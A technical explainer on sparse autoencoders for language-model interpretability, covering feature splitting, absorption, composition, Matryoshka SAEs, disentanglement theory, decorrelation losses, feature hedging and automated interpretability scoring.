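# Disentangled and Monosemantic Features in Sparse Autoencoders: How to Train for Them and How to Test Them

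## How sparse autoencoders work and how their features fail

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to describe that activity in terms a person can read. When a language model processes text, each layer holds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or a fragment of a word). The SAE converts this vector into a short list of active features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands, and rebuilds the original numbers from them. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, so that a person reading the list could see that the model is representing, say, a German scientist or a line of computer code. SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute.

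A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept across its whole range of activations. A set of features is disentangled if we can read or change each concept separately from the others. Much of the difficulty with SAEs arises because each feature can look monosemantic while the set remains entangled.

### From neurons to directions

Researchers first looked for readable units in individual neurons, but these turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition (Elhage et al., 2022), the hypothesis that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors rather than as a single neuron. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but for far more that are nearly perpendicular, and their small overlaps do little harm as long as few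 concepts are present at once. Each neuron contributes to many directions, so it appears to respond to many concepts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes superposition as only the likely cause of polysemantic neurons, but SAEs still depend on the idea because they learn a set of directions.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write $x$ for an activation vector. The encoder turns it into feature activations $f(x)$, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

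$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a rule that sets most activations to zero. Each feature $i$ has a decoder direction $d_i$, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active, so the output is simply $b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. There are normally many more features than dimensions. The loss has the general form

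$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

where the squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, $S$ charges for activity at a price $\lambda$, and the auxiliary term, which some designs leave out, revives features that have stopped firing. The average number of active features per input is the L0. Four rules for enforcing sparsity are in common use:

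- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and charges for the sum of all activations, $S(f) = \|f\|_1$.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the $b \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $b$ inputs, so the number can vary from one input to the next; after training, a global threshold replaces the ranking.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, zeroes everything below it, and penalises the L0 itself.

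Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that all of these methods have side effects. The L1 penalty shrinks activations that ought to be large, which hurts reconstruction. A network can also lower the penalty without becoming sparser by lengthening the decoder vectors and shrinking the activations to match, so Bricken and colleagues (2023) fixed every decoder vector at length one. TopK uses the same number of active features for a simple input as for a complicated one. With JumpReLU, experimenters can't set the L0 directly and have to search for a penalty that produces the level they want, which has led to comparisons between SAEs of noticeably different sparsity.

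Limiting an SAE to a few active features at a time should give each feature one meaning if the network forms each activation vector by adding up a handful of concept directions. Without that limit, an SAE with more features than dimensions could rebuild its inputs in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. With it, the shortest accurate description of a vector should use just the concept directions that make it up. A feature that mixed two unrelated concepts would fire when only one was present and add something false to the reconstruction. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues, and separately Cunningham and colleagues, applied SAEs to small transformer language models and reported interpretable features that seemed monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might recover the model's "true features".

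However, the loss has no term for meaning. It rewards the shortest accurate description, which matches the underlying concepts only if they do not imply one another and the dictionary has no spare features for combinations of them. Real concepts often do imply one another, and large dictionaries have features to spare. Reconstruction error does not reveal the resulting mismatch. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features and an L0 between 35 and 44. Mean squared error fell with each increase in dictionary size, from 2.72 to 1.14, even though the features in the larger dictionaries were often worse units of analysis.

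### Feature splitting

A concept that has one feature in a small dictionary may have several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for base64 text (a way of encoding binary data as letters and digits) split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a plainer case in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. An SAE with about 16,000 features had separate features for tokens beginning with capital L and lower-case l, which a single feature might have covered.

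It is debatable whether feature splitting is a failure. Chanin and colleagues think it need not be, because the split features are easy to find and some purposes call for the finer distinction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, worry more about losing the general feature. If a dictionary has features for the comma, the full stop and the question mark but none for punctuation, the punctuation direction is only a component of each specific feature's decoder direction, although the language model may well use the general concept.

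As dictionaries grow, they learn new features as well as splitting existing ones. Leask and colleagues compared decoder directions across SAEs of different sizes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match among the 768 in the smaller SAE. Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried new information.

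To count splits, we need to know exactly which tokens a concept applies to. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token, which is easy to check and which Gemma-2-2B identifies well. Their prompt gives a few worked examples (such as that "tartan" begins with T) and then a new word, and they record the activation vector at that word. To build a k-sparse probe, they fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the SAE's features, keep the $k$ features with the largest weights, and train an ordinary linear classifier on those alone. The probe's F1 score combines precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it identifies.

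An added feature counts as a split if going from $k$ to $k+1$ features raises F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08 and every later one by less than 0.01. The 0.03 cut-off is a judgement call, but the exact value apparently matters little, since Chanin and colleagues report that anything between 0.01 and 0.05 works.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature fires in most of the cases it seems to stand for, but fails to fire in some because a more specific feature supplies its direction instead. In one Gemma Scope SAE, at layer 3, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that looks like a detector for tokens beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on the token "short", but a feature for that word does. The "short" feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for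 the letter S, about a fifth of the general feature's, but the feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

They then tested whether the model uses this component. Setting the "short" feature to zero (an ablation) had a far larger effect on the model's answer than ablating any other feature. After they removed the S component from the feature's direction, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. Someone who looked only at inputs where the S feature fires would miss the fault, because it occurs only on inputs where the feature doesn't fire.

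The absorption rate measures how often absorption occurs. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues take the features that the k-sparse probe selected and collect the tokens that a linear probe on the raw activation vector classifies correctly but on which none of those features fires. For each of these tokens, they use ablation to estimate how much every feature contributes to the correct letter's lead over the other letters. A token counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the linear probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens beginning with that letter that the linear probe classifies correctly.

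Every SAE tested showed absorption: the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope, L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more. The measured rate is probably too low, because the metric misses cases where several features share the absorption or where the general feature still fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has already moved the spelling information to another token. More seriously, the tests cover only spelling. Missed cases would matter much more in a detector for a concept such as deceptive behaviour, but nobody has a complete list of true cases to check such a detector against.

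### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a toy model small enough to work through by hand. Its four concepts are orthogonal unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_4$ in a 50-dimensional space. The first is present with probability 0.25 and each of the others with probability 0.05. Each input is the sum of the vectors present, all at strength 1. The SAE has four features, a ReLU and an L1 penalty.

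When the concepts occur independently, the trained SAE learns one feature per concept, with the right directions. Merging concepts would not help. Suppose the decoder direction of feature 2, which handles $c_2$, also included $c_1$, so that feature 1 could stay off whenever both concepts were present. The first concept is absent from three quarters of the inputs that contain $c_2$, and on all of those feature 2 would wrongly add $c_1$ to the reconstruction. No other feature could subtract it, because activations are never negative. The SAE also has no fifth feature to represent the combination.

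Now let $c_2$ occur only when $c_1$ does, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", and keep its overall frequency at 5%. The inputs that contained $c_2$ alone, and that made merging costly, no longer exist. Leaving aside the third and fourth concepts, two solutions compete:

| Input | Probability | Active features, faithful solution | Active features, absorbing solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ alone | 0.20 | feature 1 | feature 1 |
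| $c_1 + c_2$ | 0.05 | features 1 and 2 | feature 2 |
| neither | 0.75 | none | none |

The absorbing solution has encoder vectors $c_1 - c_2$ and $c_2$, and decoder directions $c_1$ and $c_1 + c_2$. On the input $c_1$, feature 1 computes 1 and feature 2 computes 0, so the output is $c_1$. On the input $c_1 + c_2$, feature 1 computes $1 - 1 = 0$ and feature 2 computes 1, so the output is $c_1 + c_2$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the squared error cannot distinguish this solution from the faithful one. The penalty is lower for the absorbing solution, because its average sum of activations is $0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$, compared with $0.20 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.30$ for the faithful one. It is still lower if decoder directions are fixed at length one, because feature 2 then fires at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ on $c_1 + c_2$, while the faithful solution's two activations sum to 2.

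The trained SAE learned the absorbing solution for the first two concepts but still recovered the third and fourth correctly. Chanin and colleagues prove that in this setting the penalty falls steadily as absorption rises from none to complete.

Real concepts vary in strength and do not imply each other without exception, so two runs of the toy model included these irregularities. In the first, the strength of $c_1$ varied somewhat, and feature 1 no longer always shut off completely when both concepts were present. It fired at 0.22 when both had strength 1, and at zero once $c_1$ dropped to 0.75. In the second, $c_2$ occurred without $c_1$ in 5% of its appearances, and feature 1 fired at 0.67 with both concepts present, compared with 1.00 for $c_1$ alone. The absorption rate would not count the cases where feature 1 fired weakly as absorption. Removing the L1 penalty does not prevent absorption,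 which was just as clear in a BatchTopK SAE trained on a version of the toy model with twelve concepts. A BatchTopK SAE has a limited budget of activations, so leaving one feature off lets it use another to reconstruct something else.

### Feature composition

In the toy model, independence protected the SAE only because the dictionary had no spare features. Leask and colleagues describe what happens when it does. Suppose each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six features are enough, with two active per input. Given nine, an SAE can assign one to each combination, such as "blue square" or "red triangle", and activate only one per input. Each of these features is perfectly precise, but we can no longer read or change "blue" on its own, so the set is not disentangled.

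To test whether features in a real SAE are composed of simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. If a direction is a sum of simpler directions, a sparse dictionary trained on many directions should recover the simpler ones. The first SAE was trained on GPT-2 and had 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304, with about four active for each direction. It decomposed the feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E.

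As a check, the language model GPT-4o-mini received descriptions of a feature's parts and had to choose which of five features they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts are therefore informative, but they describe the features incompletely, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

Bussmann and colleagues use a cheaper measure, the mean nearest-neighbour cosine. For every feature one finds the other feature whose decoder direction is most similar, and averages those similarities over the dictionary:

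$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

In the colour and shape example, if the six underlying directions are at right angles, six faithful features score 0. Nine composed features score 0.5, because features such as "blue square" and "blue circle" share one of their two underlying directions.

Absorption also raises both measures. In the toy model, the absorbing feature's direction is $c_1 + c_2$, which a meta-SAE would decompose just as easily, and its cosine similarity with feature 1 is 0.71 instead of the faithful value of 0. The Einstein feature may be a case of absorption, since a mention of Einstein implies a scientist much as "short" implies the letter S. A high score shows that features share content, but not which failure caused it. A low score is only weak evidence that they don't if the training loss penalised overlap between decoder directions, since that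 lowers the score by construction. Bussmann and colleagues call their features more disentangled partly because of this measure, but it describes the weights and does not test whether changing one concept disturbs another.

### The Matryoshka SAE

Their own remedy, named after the Russian nesting dolls, keeps the encoder and decoder and changes the loss. One chooses a series of dictionary sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last being the full dictionary, and requires the first $m_i$ features to rebuild the input without help from the rest, for every $i$:

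$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\| x - \Big(b_{dec} + \sum_{j \le m_i} f_j(x)\,d_j\Big) \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Early features take part in every reconstruction and so have to be widely useful, while late ones can specialise. This penalises absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary in the toy model contains only feature 1. On the input $c_1 + c_2$, the squared error is 1 if feature 1 fires, because $c_2$ is left unexplained, and 2 if it doesn't, because neither concept is reconstructed. The error therefore rises when the general feature fails to fire on an input that contains its concept. However, a small dictionary can also cause feature hedging, in which a general feature takes in part of a correlated concept that has no feature yet.

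In their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. On average, one feature per first letter was enough, compared with three for BatchTopK, and the cosine similarity between nearest-neighbour features was substantially lower. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

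However, the features' automated interpretability scores were about the same as for BatchTopK. These scores come from a language model that describes a feature and then predicts where it will fire. A tenfold difference in absorption barely changed the scores, so a good score is no evidence that a feature fires everywhere it should.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained several SAE designs, each with 24,576 features, on GPT-2 Small, and Matryoshka SAEs again did much better than TopK on splitting, absorption and composition. A design that selects features with matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but did worse than TopK on all three measures. The paper's own design, Tree SAE, assigns each specific feature to a parent and lets it fire only when the parent does. It roughly matched Matryoshka on the same measures but had more features that never fire.

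Nesting orders features from general to specific but doesn't record which specific features belong under which general ones. Cao and colleagues show that a common way of finding these pairs, which looks for a general feature that is active almost whenever a specific one is, can mislead. In a Matryoshka SAE, they found pairs that scored above 0.98 on this test but had unrelated meanings. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that some features remain redundant or composed even in a nested dictionary, and that nothing in the loss ensures a second training run will find the same features.

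## Deciding which property a feature should have

A training loss can improve one property of a dictionary and leave another nearly unchanged. Bussmann and colleagues, for example, cut absorption tenfold while their features' interpretability scores hardly changed. The word "disentangled" tends to hide this distinction. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call the term vague, even though it names a central goal of representation learning. For SAEs, it helps to separate six properties, because each has its own test.

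| Property | Condition | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | The feature is active only when one concept is present | Activations, and labels for the concept |
| Invariance | The activation stays the same under a chosen set of changes to the input | Pairs of inputs, before and after the change |
| Orthogonal directions | $d_i \cdot d_j = 0$ | Decoder weights only |
| Uncorrelated activations | $E[f_i f_j] = E[f_i]\,E[f_j]$ | Activations over a dataset |
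| Statistical independence | $P(f_i, f_j) = P(f_i)\,P(f_j)$ for all values | The joint distribution of activations |
| Separate effects | Changing $f_i$ changes its own concept in the model's behaviour and no other | Interventions on the model |

### Why no property guarantees the next

The Gemma Scope feature for tokens beginning with S seems to have one meaning, but it is not invariant. If we replace a word on which it fires with "short", the feature switches off, even though "short" also begins with S.

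Invariant features need not have orthogonal directions. Features for "blue square" and "blue circle" could each activate however the phrase is worded, such as "a square that is blue", even though their decoder directions are not orthogonal.

Two features can have orthogonal directions and still always fire together. Suppose an HTML feature and an angle-bracket feature are orthogonal, and both fire on the same tenth of the inputs at the same strength. Their cosine similarity is 0 and their correlation is 1. An SAE would normally merge such a pair so that only one feature has to activate, but a penalty on overlapping directions does not encourage this. Features with overlapping directions can also be only weakly correlated. If three colours and three shapes appear in all nine combinations equally often, "blue square" and "blue circle" overlap in direction but have a correlation of only −0.125.

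Two features can be uncorrelated and still be dependent. Let feature $a$ take the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and let $b$ be 1 when $a$ is 1 and 0 otherwise. The average of $a$ is 1, the average of $b$ is 1/3, and the average of their product is also 1/3, so the covariance is $1/3 - 1 \times 1/3 = 0$. Yet $a$ completely determines $b$. A decorrelation loss would not penalize this pair, because correlation measures only how well a straight line predicts one variable from the other.

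Finally, even when features are independent, changing one can change more than one concept. Suppose texts are English or French and formal or informal, with all four combinations equally common. Feature 1 is on for French. Feature 2 is on for formal French and informal English. Feature 2 is on half the time in either language, so the two features are independent, and together they determine both language and register. But if we start from formal French and switch off only feature 1, the code then represents informal English, so both language and register have changed.

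Some of these properties are also wrong as targets. Take the parent and child concepts from the toy model of absorption, where the parent occurs with probability 0.25 and the child with probability 0.05, always alongside the parent. Their correlation is

$$\frac{0.05 - 0.25 \times 0.05}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}\;\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}} \approx 0.40.$$

Two features that track these concepts perfectly will have the same correlation as the concepts, so a loss can force it to zero only by making one of the features inaccurate. If the child feature stays accurate, zero correlation requires the parent feature to fire at about 0.21 of its normal strength whenever the child is present. Under absorption, the parent feature stays off in those cases and the correlation is −0.11. A penalty on the squared correlation would therefore be about twelve times lower for absorption than for two accurate features.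 We could still read and change the accurate features separately despite their correlation.

### Choosing which changes are irrelevant

Invariance is defined only relative to a specified set of changes. When "carbon tax" becomes "levy on emissions", a feature for climate policy should stay active, but a feature for the word "tax" should switch off. A loss that penalises every feature for reacting to paraphrases therefore also penalises word features when they correctly switch off.

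Image researchers make this choice when they pick which distortions to train with. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing et al., 2021) trained a network to give similar outputs for two distorted copies of one image. The distortions were cropping, resizing, horizontal flips, colour changes, conversion to greyscale, blurring and solarisation (inverting the bright pixels). These suit object recognition, but a network fully invariant to greyscale conversion could not tell a red apple from a green one.

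A feature that never changes is invariant to everything, so an invariance loss also needs a term that preserves information. When Zbontar and colleagues removed that term, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the network's outputs fell from 71.4% to 57.3% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they removed the invariance term instead, accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance.

### Independent component analysis and β-VAE

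Statisticians studied the difference between uncorrelated and independent variables long before SAEs. Factor analysis tries to recover hidden factors $s$ and a mixing matrix $A$ from observed mixtures $x = As$. If the factors are Gaussian, uncorrelated and of equal variance, their joint density depends only on the length of the vector $s$, so any rotation of the factors yields equally good factors and the same distribution of data. The covariances are also too few to determine $A$, since $n$ factors give about $n^2/2$ distinct covariances and $A$ has $n^2$ entries.

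Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the factors are independent and not Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that this makes the linear problem identifiable, so the data determine the factors apart from their order and scale. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the original factors are the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. Independence is not enough to identify the factors if the mixing can be any nonlinear function and the samples have no order in time or other structure.

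Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, nevertheless tried to find such factors in images without labels. They defined a disentangled representation as one in which each unit is sensitive to a single factor, such as position or lighting, and relatively invariant to the others. Their method builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes an input as a Gaussian distribution over a short code $z$, draws a sample from it and reconstructs the input from the sample. Training maximises

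$$E_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards reconstruction, and the second measures how far the code's distribution is from $p(z)$, a Gaussian with independent coordinates of equal variance. An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$. Larger values of $\beta$ restrict the information in the code and push its coordinates towards independence. With $\beta$ between 5 and 250, individual coordinates controlled factors such as the angle of a face or the leg style of a chair.

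Higgins and colleagues note that checking correlations is not enough to show that training succeeded, because independent units may not match the factors that generated the data. Their test generates pairs of images that share one factor, such as size, and differ at random in the rest. A linear classifier then tries to identify the shared factor from the average differences between the paired images' codes. This test works only when the experimenter knows the true factors.

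### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a paper published at a 2019 conference, proved that no method can find the factors in arbitrary data without further assumptions. The theorem has these premises:

- There are at least two factors, and they are independent.
- The factors have a probability density, as continuous quantities usually do.
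- The learner sees only samples of the data $x$, without labels or other information about the factors.
- Nothing restricts how the factors produce the data.

Under these conditions, infinitely many one-to-one functions turn the factors $z$ into new variables $f(z)$ with exactly the same distribution, although every new variable depends on every old one. We can build one by rescaling each factor so that it becomes Gaussian, rotating the result so that every coordinate mixes all the others, and then undoing the rescaling. A process that generates images from $f(z)$ can produce the same images with the same probabilities as one that generates them from $z$. We therefore can't tell from any amount of data which variables are the real factors, even though a representation that is disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other.

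The theorem leaves open the possibility that a method's inductive biases (its built-in preferences) might suit real data. Locatello and colleagues tested this with more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they report that the choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. A good run with poor settings could easily beat a bad run with the best settings, and they found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels.

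They also found that most of the methods made the sampled codes less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the mean of each code's distribution as the representation, and these means generally became more correlated as the penalty grew. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the means directly. A loss added to an SAE can likewise enforce a property on the values it is computed from without enforcing it on the values that people later use.

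### What sparsity adds

An SAE does not meet all the premises. Its decoder is linear, so the last premise fails, which rules out many entangled alternatives. For example, if a text's activation vector is the sum of a language direction and a register direction, no linear decoder can reconstruct the vectors for all four kinds of text from features 1 and 2 above. Rotations and other linear mixtures are still possible, and sparsity helps rule them out. Linear ICA needs non-Gaussian variables, and a concept that is absent from most inputs is far from Gaussian. Such a concept also has no ordinary density, because much of its probability is exactly at zero, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it.

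Rhodes and Lee point out in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization* that an L1 penalty changes when the features are rotated, and that one standard form of ICA is equivalent to sparse coding with such a penalty. Suppose two concepts each have strength 1 when present. If only one is present, the correct axes give the code (1, 0), with a penalty of 1, while axes rotated by 45° give two entries of about 0.71, with a penalty of 1.41. If both are present, the penalty is 2 on the correct axes and still 1.41 on the rotated ones. The L1 penalty therefore favours the correct axes if the concepts mostly occur apart, but the rotated axes have the lower total penalty once joint appearances are more than about 0.71 times as common as single ones.

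The sparsity constraint does not make the concepts independent, and their dependence leads to absorption. This dependence is also unlikely to help, since Locatello and colleagues expect a theorem similar to theirs to hold for dependent factors. A very large dictionary weakens the constraint further. A commenter on the forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* argued that an SAE of unlimited width could reach perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity by splitting features as far as possible, which would discard all the structure in the data. The post's author doubted that a single encoder layer could keep so many similar features from firing together.

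Each SAE design also relies on assumptions about geometry. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK suits concepts that lie at different angles and need similar numbers of features. On synthetic clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU features had low F1 scores for a concept that no flat boundary could isolate, and TopK reconstructed concepts poorly when they had more dimensions than the number of features it could activate at once. The same problems could arise in a language model that arranges the days of the week in a circle.

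Additional observations can also get around the theorem. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes how auxiliary variables, such as labels that carry information about the factors, can resolve the ambiguity of nonlinear ICA. The order of samples in time can do the same. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) instead restricts the mixing by assuming that each source influences it independently. For an SAE, paraphrase pairs and neighbouring tokens could supply extra information, but the ICA proofs would apply only if those data met their conditions.

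### Decorrelation losses

Many auxiliary losses for SAEs resemble two methods from image recognition. Barlow Twins takes its name from the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that the senses recode their inputs into statistically independent components. The loss asks for less. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, over a batch of images, between output $i$ for one distorted copy and output $j$ for the other. Training minimises

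$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2.$$

The first sum rewards invariance, and the second removes correlation between different outputs. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) observes that the second sum deals only with pairs. If we add a third feature to the earlier example that is on for formal texts, every pair among the three features is independent, yet any two determine the third. No pairwise penalty can detect this redundancy.

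Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, use three separate terms for invariance, variance and covariance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda s + \mu\,(v_1 + v_2) + \nu\,(c_1 + c_2)$$

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the first and second distorted copies of the images in a batch. The term $s$ is the mean squared distance between the outputs for the two copies of an image. The variance term $v$ penalises any output whose standard deviation falls below a target of 1, which prevents the constant solution. The term $c$ is the sum of the squared covariances between different outputs, divided by the number of outputs.

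Bardes and colleagues apply this loss to the output of an extra network, the expander, which maps a representation of 2,048 numbers nonlinearly to 8,192. By decorrelating the 8,192 numbers, they aim to reduce dependence among the original 2,048, including dependence that correlation doesn't measure. They then discard the expander and use the smaller representation.

Both methods reached 73.2% accuracy with a linear classifier on ImageNet. This accuracy measures how useful the whole representation is, and a linear classifier can combine many outputs that have no clear meaning individually. The variance target would also need to change for an SAE. A feature that fires at strength 1 on one token in 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a target of 1 would push it to fire much more often or much more strongly.

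### Feature hedging

Even if sparsity favours the right directions, the dictionary may have too few features to represent them. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a narrow SAE mixes parts of correlated concepts into the features it has. Unlike absorption, this hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in narrower dictionaries.

Their simplest toy model has two orthogonal concepts and an SAE with a single feature. The first concept, $c_1$, occurs with probability 0.25, and its relation to $c_2$ varies:

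| $P(c_2)$ when $c_1$ is present | $P(c_2)$ when $c_1$ is absent | What the feature learns | Effect of a larger L1 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | $c_1$ | No mixing to remove |
| 0.2 | 0 | $c_1$ plus some $c_2$ | None |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | $c_1$ plus some $c_2$ at a weight of 0.001 | No mixing at a weight of 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | $c_1$ minus some $c_2$ | None |

In the third row, the correlation between the concepts is only about 0.13, but it still causes mixing when the L1 weight is low. A larger weight helps there because a feature that includes some $c_2$ also fires when $c_2$ occurs alone, and those extra activations increase the penalty. In the second row, $c_2$ never occurs alone, so mixing adds no extra activations to penalize. In the fourth row, the negative component makes the feature fire less, so the penalty doesn't discourage mixing there either. When Chanin and colleagues gave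 the SAE a feature for each concept, it recovered both correctly in the third and fourth rows. In the second row, giving it both features would have led to absorption.

A short calculation shows why mixing lowers the reconstruction error in the second row. It leaves out the offsets and the penalty, and assumes the feature uses the same unit-length direction for encoding and decoding. If that direction is exactly $c_1$, the SAE misses $c_2$ on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the direction towards $c_2$ adds a small error whenever $c_1$ occurs alone, but removes more error when both occur. The average error is lowest, at about 0.038, when the direction contains 0.24 times as much $c_2$ as $c_1$. In the trained SAE, this ratio was about a quarter.

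This feature fires exactly when $c_1$ is present, so it would pass an activation-based test for having one meaning. But strengthening it would also add $c_2$ to the language model's activation vector.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained dictionary and continued training. For comparison, they also trained the original dictionary on the same text. If the old features had included parts of concepts that now had their own features, their decoder directions should move more along the new features' directions than along random ones. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this movement was much larger for dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer than for larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536. In one example, an older feature for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link CSS files, lost part of the CSS concept when a new feature represented those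 files.

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, which makes them prone to hedging, so Chanin and colleagues gave each nested reconstruction its own weight. On Gemma-2-2B, with ten training runs per setting, weighting each dictionary about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one gave better results on sparse probing and feature splitting than equal weights or no nesting. Absorption remained low. The best weights differed between two tests of whether features separate concepts, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain why.

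## Scoring whether a feature has one meaning, and training on the score

Most concepts have no complete list of true cases to check a feature against, so researchers use substitute scores to judge whether a feature has one meaning. The scores that take the most compute use language models to describe a feature and test the description. Others take less compute and measure how similar the inputs that activate a feature are. One of these, MonoScore, has also been used as a training loss, which makes it weaker evidence about the features trained with it.

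### Automated interpretation

Bills and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI devised the standard procedure, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes in detail. For each neuron in GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 read five 64-token passages on which the neuron fired strongly, along with the neuron's activation on each token, rounded to a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a description of the neuron. In a separate step, GPT-4 received only this description and some new passages, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Of 307,200 neurons, only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher.

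Predicting every token is slow, so Paulo and colleagues (2024) at the research group EleutherAI gave the judge simpler questions. In detection, the judge decides whether a passage activates the feature at all. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. This cut the cost of scoring 1.5 million features from about \$200,000 to \$1,300. The new scores have a correlation of 0.61 with the original one, so they are not interchangeable with it.

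The result also depends on which passages the judge receives. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of passages would probably contain neither, so the judge could answer "does not fire" every time and be right, regardless of the description. Including passages that activate the feature, as EleutherAI does, avoids this problem. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that the original score is also biased toward broad descriptions. The description "stop" can score well for a feature that fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop", because it covers all the true cases and the false alarms lower the score only slightly.

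A more basic problem is that a description can list several triggers. "Mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" would predict the imaginary feature perfectly, even though the feature has two meanings. Zhang and Wang conclude that automated interpretation measures whether someone can put a feature's triggers into words, not how many concepts they cover. A low score is ambiguous too, because the judge may have failed to understand a subtle concept.

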